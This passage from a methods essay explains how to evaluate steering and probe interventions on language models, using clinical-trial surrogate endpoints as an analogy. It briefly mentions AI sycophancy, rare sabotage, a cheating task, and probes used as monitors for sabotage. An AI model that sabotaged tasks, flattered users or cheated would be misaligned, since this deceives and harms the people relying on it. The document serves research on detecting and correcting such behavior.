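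| Outcome | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrest survived | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |

The investigators stopped this part of the trial. The extra beats predicted sudden death and the drugs suppressed them, but 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died by the final count, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, according to a summary in Journal Watch.

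In the same year, the statistician Prentice proposed a strict definition of a surrogate in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Researchers usually apply it as four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint* lists:

1. The treatment changes the true outcome.
2. The treatment changes the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the outcome are correlated.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the outcome no longer depends on the treatment.

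With Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome, the fourth condition is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The heart drugs failed this test. They reduced the number of extra beats but did not reduce deaths. If a patient's risk had depended only on that number, with more beats meaning more risk, deaths would have fallen too.

The fourth condition amounts to complete mediation, so unmeasured common causes can distort it too. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard. *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* points out that even if a surrogate meets this standard, a treatment's effect on the surrogate doesn't establish an effect on the outcome. For example, if extra heartbeats raised the risk of death only above ten an hour, a drug that cut them from eight to six an hour would not save any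 lives.

Steering along a probe's own direction meets the second condition by arithmetic. Checking the other three requires data on the model's decisions.

### A control that matches the intervention

An intervention should change both the internal measure and the decision more than a matched random control does. The clearest reason for this control comes from Basu and colleagues, who found that switching off random concepts in Steerling-8B corrected more missed emergencies than switching off the danger concepts. The internal measure should also come from a different probe than the one that supplied the steering direction.

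Giving the random push the same length is a weak form of matching, because two pushes of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, matched the disturbance instead. They adjusted each push until it changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated text by a fixed amount, which they measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

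KL = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is a token's probability before the push and q is its probability afterwards. The target was about 0.1, which for a single choice between two tokens corresponds to a shift from 50–50 to about 71–29.

They steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users regardless of the truth. The push raised the model's preference for the intended answers by 4.23 logits on average. They compared it with 320 directions of each of three kinds:

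| Control directions | Spread of cosines with the real direction (standard deviation) | Effect exceeded by the top 5% | Controls that beat the real direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random, within the eight directions in which activations vary most | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Built from the same examples with signs flipped at random | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

An ordinary random direction is nearly perpendicular to the real one and easy to beat. The sign-flipped controls are much harder to beat. The real direction is an average of differences between paired examples, and each of these controls reverses a random selection of the differences before averaging. If k of B controls do at least as well as the real direction, the p-value is

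p = (k + 1)/(B + 1)

For 4 of 320 controls, p is 5/321, or .016, which missed the .01 threshold Luo and colleagues had set in advance. However, all four had cosines above 0.80 with the real direction, so they were partial copies of it. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing these cosines with the result, since computing them takes one line of algebra and no further runs of the model.

A control built from scrambled labels can expose a problem that random directions miss. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. Three models chose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often with this cue. Eftekharizadeh tested whether the models used a representation of the cue when they later explained their answers. In one model, a fitted direction recovered the cue very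 accurately, and intervening on it had a clearly larger effect than intervening on a random direction. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on which answer the cue had named.

### A decision chosen in advance

Researchers should choose the decision and the rule for success before they see the results. Liu's 29 attempts to correct medical answers show why. If 29 independent interventions all did nothing, the chance that at least one would still reach p < .05 is

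1 − 0.95²⁹ ≈ 0.77

Eftekharizadeh guarded against this by splitting the questions into three sets, one for building the methods, one for choosing settings such as the layer, and one for a single final analysis. A fourth model passed the final test on one measure, but the real and control edits turned out to differ in size. Eftekharizadeh reported both facts and did not change the criterion.

An intervention study should measure the model's decision as well as a score that leads to it. When Luo and colleagues tested steering on new data, the shift in preference carried over in Qwen, but an improvement in accuracy did not carry over in any of the models they had selected. The score is still worth recording because it can reveal an effect too small to change any answers.

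The decision must also be one that the intervention could plausibly affect. This was uncertain for many of the behaviors that Forscher and colleagues pooled.

### Losses and doses

The number of errors an intervention corrects means little without the number of right answers it loses. In another experiment, Basu and colleagues set each danger concept to a high value taken from correctly flagged cases. This corrected 19 of 85 misses (22%) but lost 24 of 47 detections (51%).

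Losses can also occur outside the task. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* lists less coherent text and weaker general capabilities among the side effects that researchers have found. It describes current evaluations as fragmented. For example, one benchmark covers reliability in deployment and another covers 32 languages.

An average can hide test items on which an intervention made the result worse. In the sycophancy experiment, the average effect was +4.23, but the seventh-worst of the 128 test items moved 1.5 logits in the wrong direction. Luo and colleagues had required in advance that this low end of the results also beat the controls, and it beat none of the three kinds.

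The effect should grow with the strength of the push, at least until the push begins to damage the model. The triage experiment at layer 23 is more convincing because its net gain rose from 0 to 15 detections as the strength increased. A push in the opposite direction should have the opposite effect, as it did in the sycophancy experiment, where it changed the preference by −3.90.

Researchers should report an intervention's strength on a scale that others can interpret, such as a fraction of the activations' typical length. They should also report the range of strengths they tried, which Xun did not do. They should fix this range in advance, because raising the strength until something happens is another way of searching for a favorable result. The amount of training is the equivalent of strength for an intervention that retrains the model.

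### New contexts and later dates

Changing the format can remove an effect. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with five random directions of the same length. The vectors' average standardized advantage over the random directions was 4.94 with the original answer labels and 0.00 with the labels reversed.

A push that only favored a label would have had the opposite effect after the reversal. If the vectors favored both an answer's content and its label, the two effects could cancel and leave an advantage of zero. The advantage was 4.71 with arbitrary labels and 5.49 when the model gave its answer directly, so a researcher who tried only the other three formats would have missed the problem.

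The new contexts should include the conditions in which people will use the model. For a chatbot, that means testing after long conversations, because Lampinen and colleagues saw a steering effect reverse after a dialogue about chakras.

A change made by training also needs a later test because it may not last, just as the changes in people's implicit scores were short-lived. Developers may train the model further, and users may argue with it. Researchers can imitate both by repeating the test after unrelated training and after a challenge like those Slocum and colleagues used on implanted beliefs.

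### Testing the route

The training that Slocum and colleagues used changed both a truth probe's readings and the model's decisions, but it may have produced the two changes separately. To show that a change in decisions works through a particular representation, researchers have to intervene on that representation as well.

Suppose, as an invented example, that training raises the share of dangerous cases a model flags from 50% to 70%. Researchers can run the trained model with the representation held at its original values. If the share falls to 55%, 15 of the 20 points gained depend on the change in the representation. They can also copy only the representation's new values into the original model. If the share rises to 62%, the new values produce 12 points by themselves. The two figures can differ because the new values' effect may depend partly on other things that training changed.

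Copying needs its own control because, as Eftekharizadeh points out, activations from any other run can shift a model's output, whatever they represent. If copying neutral activations raised the share from 50% to 56%, only 6 of the 12 points would depend on what the original copied activations represent. Researchers also have to use separate probes to check that the block changed its target and little else, with scores like those of Canby and colleagues.

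Even together, several of these tests may not show what a component does. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns against assigning a meaning to a component just because probes can read information from it, removing it changes behavior, and that change can be reversed. The paper calls for matched interventions that test the proposed meaning directly.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

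Few claims need all of this evidence. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. In roughly half, the wording could suggest more than the method had established, for example when a paper used "encodes" for something a probe could read. They call the comparison a pilot study and attribute the gap to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

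| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "The information is present" | A probe reads it on new examples, and better than in a suitable comparison model | Whether the model uses it |
| "It predicts behavior" | The measure predicts decisions on new cases like those it will meet | Whether changing it would change the decisions |
| "The intervention changes behavior" | A decision chosen in advance moves more than under matched controls, with losses counted, at several strengths and in new contexts; for a trained change, also at a later date | Which representation is responsible |
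| "It does so through this representation" | All of the above, a verified change in the representation, and tests that block or restore it | Whether other routes could produce the same change |

A developer who only needs different behavior can stop at the third claim. An employer who uses Karvonen and Marks's hiring edit, for example, needs equal interview rates and sound choices, but not proof that the edit works through a representation of race. The heart trial's investigators likewise stopped two drugs because patients were dying, without first establishing how the drugs killed them.

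Evidence about how an intervention changes behavior matters more to someone who wants to explain the model or apply the same representation elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues argue that this evidence also helps predict when an intervention will stop working. That is a good reason to look for it, but a developer still has to test the intervention in the new setting.

### A worked evaluation

In this invented example, a team wants a model to flag dangerous messages more reliably. The team chooses a steering direction and strength using one set of messages, then tests both on 200 new messages, half of them dangerous. It runs each new message three times with the same decoding settings: without steering, with steering, and with a random push that disturbs the model as much as the steering does.

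| Run | Errors corrected | Right decisions lost | Net gain | Dangerous messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | – | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Steering | 24 of 80 | 10 of 120 | +14 | 70 of 100 | 36 of 100 |
| Random push | 13 of 80 | 11 of 120 | +2 | 52 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

Steering raises accuracy from 60% to 67%. A team that tested only dangerous messages would have reported a gain of 20 percentage points and missed the six extra false alarms.

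Because every run uses the same messages, the right test is a paired one. McNemar's test considers only the messages on which two runs differ in correctness. Steering improved 24 of these and spoiled 10. If it were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would occur 2.4% of the time. With b messages improved and c spoiled out of n, an approximate 95% interval for the change in accuracy is

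(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

which gives 7 ± 5.6, or a gain of between 1.4 and 12.6 percentage points.

So far the team has compared steering only with doing nothing. To show that steering beat the random push, the team has to compare the two directly. It isn't enough that the random push made no significant difference (p = .84), because the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one may itself be due to chance. Suppose steering was right and the random push wrong on 27 messages, and the reverse was true on 15. Steering's advantage is then 6 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 12.3 (p = .09).

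The team can report that this push improved accuracy on these messages, but not yet that the chosen direction matters. If the true advantage is 6 points and the runs keep disagreeing as often, about 460 messages would give an 80% chance of detecting it. The team should also try more random directions, since a single one may be unusually good or bad. If only 1 of 99 random directions improved accuracy as much as the chosen one, p would be 2/100, or .02.

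### What a null result can exclude

Basu and colleagues' autoencoder edit corrected none of the 79 missed emergencies, but that doesn't mean its true success rate is zero. If each miss had a probability r of being corrected, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no corrections would be

(1 − r)⁷⁹

If the edit's true correction rate were 4.6%, the chance of seeing no corrections would be about 2.4%, so such a rate is just compatible with the data. Basu and colleagues' 95% interval therefore runs from 0 to 4.6%. The result rules out an edit that corrects one miss in ten, but not one that corrects one in thirty. The researchers would have needed about 380 misses without a correction to lower the upper limit to 1% by the same method.

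To claim that an intervention has no meaningful effect, researchers should state in advance what size of effect would be too small to matter, then show that the whole interval around the estimated effect lies within that limit. Otherwise, they should use Eftekharizadeh's wording and say the effect is "not established" for this intervention at the place and strength tested.

A null result also needs evidence that the procedure could have detected a success. Luo and colleagues applied their full set of tests to an intervention that made models continue English text in French. The intervention passed in both Qwen and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so their standard, though strict, can be met.

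### Whether the standard costs too much

Early research has to try many ideas quickly, and fully evaluating each would leave time for only a few. In medicine, DeMets and colleagues accept intermediate outcomes as the main result of a proof-of-concept trial, whose purpose is to find out whether a treatment has any biological effect. Researchers on AI models can likewise publish a probe result or a single promising intervention, provided that they claim only what it supports. But Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, argue that even early trials should not base conclusions on a surrogate validated only by its high correlation with the outcome.

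Saving time and money is also a weaker reason to use a surrogate in studies of models than in studies of patients. *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials* recommends using a surrogate only if it would make a trial substantially shorter, smaller or cheaper, and even then advises researchers to keep recording deaths from cancer. Those deaths can take years to occur, whereas a model usually answers within seconds or minutes. Xun's study covered 192 combinations of model, checkpoint and task, all with random controls, in about 240 hours on machines with two graphics processors each.

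Running fewer controls saves effort but can weaken the evidence, as in the triage study, whose most promising result has no random control. If resources are limited, a researcher can start with one strength, one random direction and a count of losses, and run the remaining tests only if the result looks promising. Researchers who do this will abandon some interventions that would have worked at another strength.

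### When the dangerous behavior is rare

The harder objection is that researchers want internal measures because they can't observe the behavior often enough. Suppose a model sabotages its task once in 10,000 attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an intervention halves this rate, researchers would need about 470,000 attempts with the intervention and as many without it. That might be practical for short replies but not for tasks that take hours.

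Researchers can test an intervention in conditions where the behavior is more common. If a tempting scenario raises the rate to 10%, about 430 attempts in each group are enough to detect whether an intervention halves it. Anthropic's tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the cheating task given to Claude Fable 5.2 both used scenarios designed to invite misconduct. However, an intervention may work in the scenario and fail in ordinary use.

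Researchers can also justify relying on a surrogate. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, gives the example of lowering high blood pressure. It brings a patient no immediate benefit, but large trials showed that it reduces heart attacks and strokes, so trials of new blood-pressure drugs no longer had to measure those outcomes. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe methods that pool many trials to estimate how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome.

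That prediction can be poor even when the surrogate works well for individual patients. Cancer patients whose tumors shrink tend to live longer. But DeMets and colleagues discuss 24 trials of one type of immunotherapy in which the correlation between a treatment's effect on tumor shrinkage and its effect on survival was only .57, with an interval from .23 to .89. The effects on tumor shrinkage accounted for about a third of the variation in the effects on survival.

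To validate a probe this way, researchers would apply many different interventions to a behavior that occurs often enough to be counted, and check whether the change in the probe's reading predicts the change in behavior. The Word Embedding Association Test failed a similar comparison by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues. A probe that passed would still need a new check for each new kind of intervention. DeMets and colleagues give a similar warning that a surrogate valid for one drug may fail for another, even in the same class. A measure may also stop tracking behavior once developers use it as a training target.

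If neither approach is possible, researchers can report that the intervention changed the measure but that its effect on behavior is unknown. They can also use the probe as a monitor, though this is also difficult when sabotage is rare. Suppose a probe catches 90% of sabotage and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless attempts. If one attempt in 10,000 is sabotage, reviewers would have to examine about 110 alarms to find each real case.
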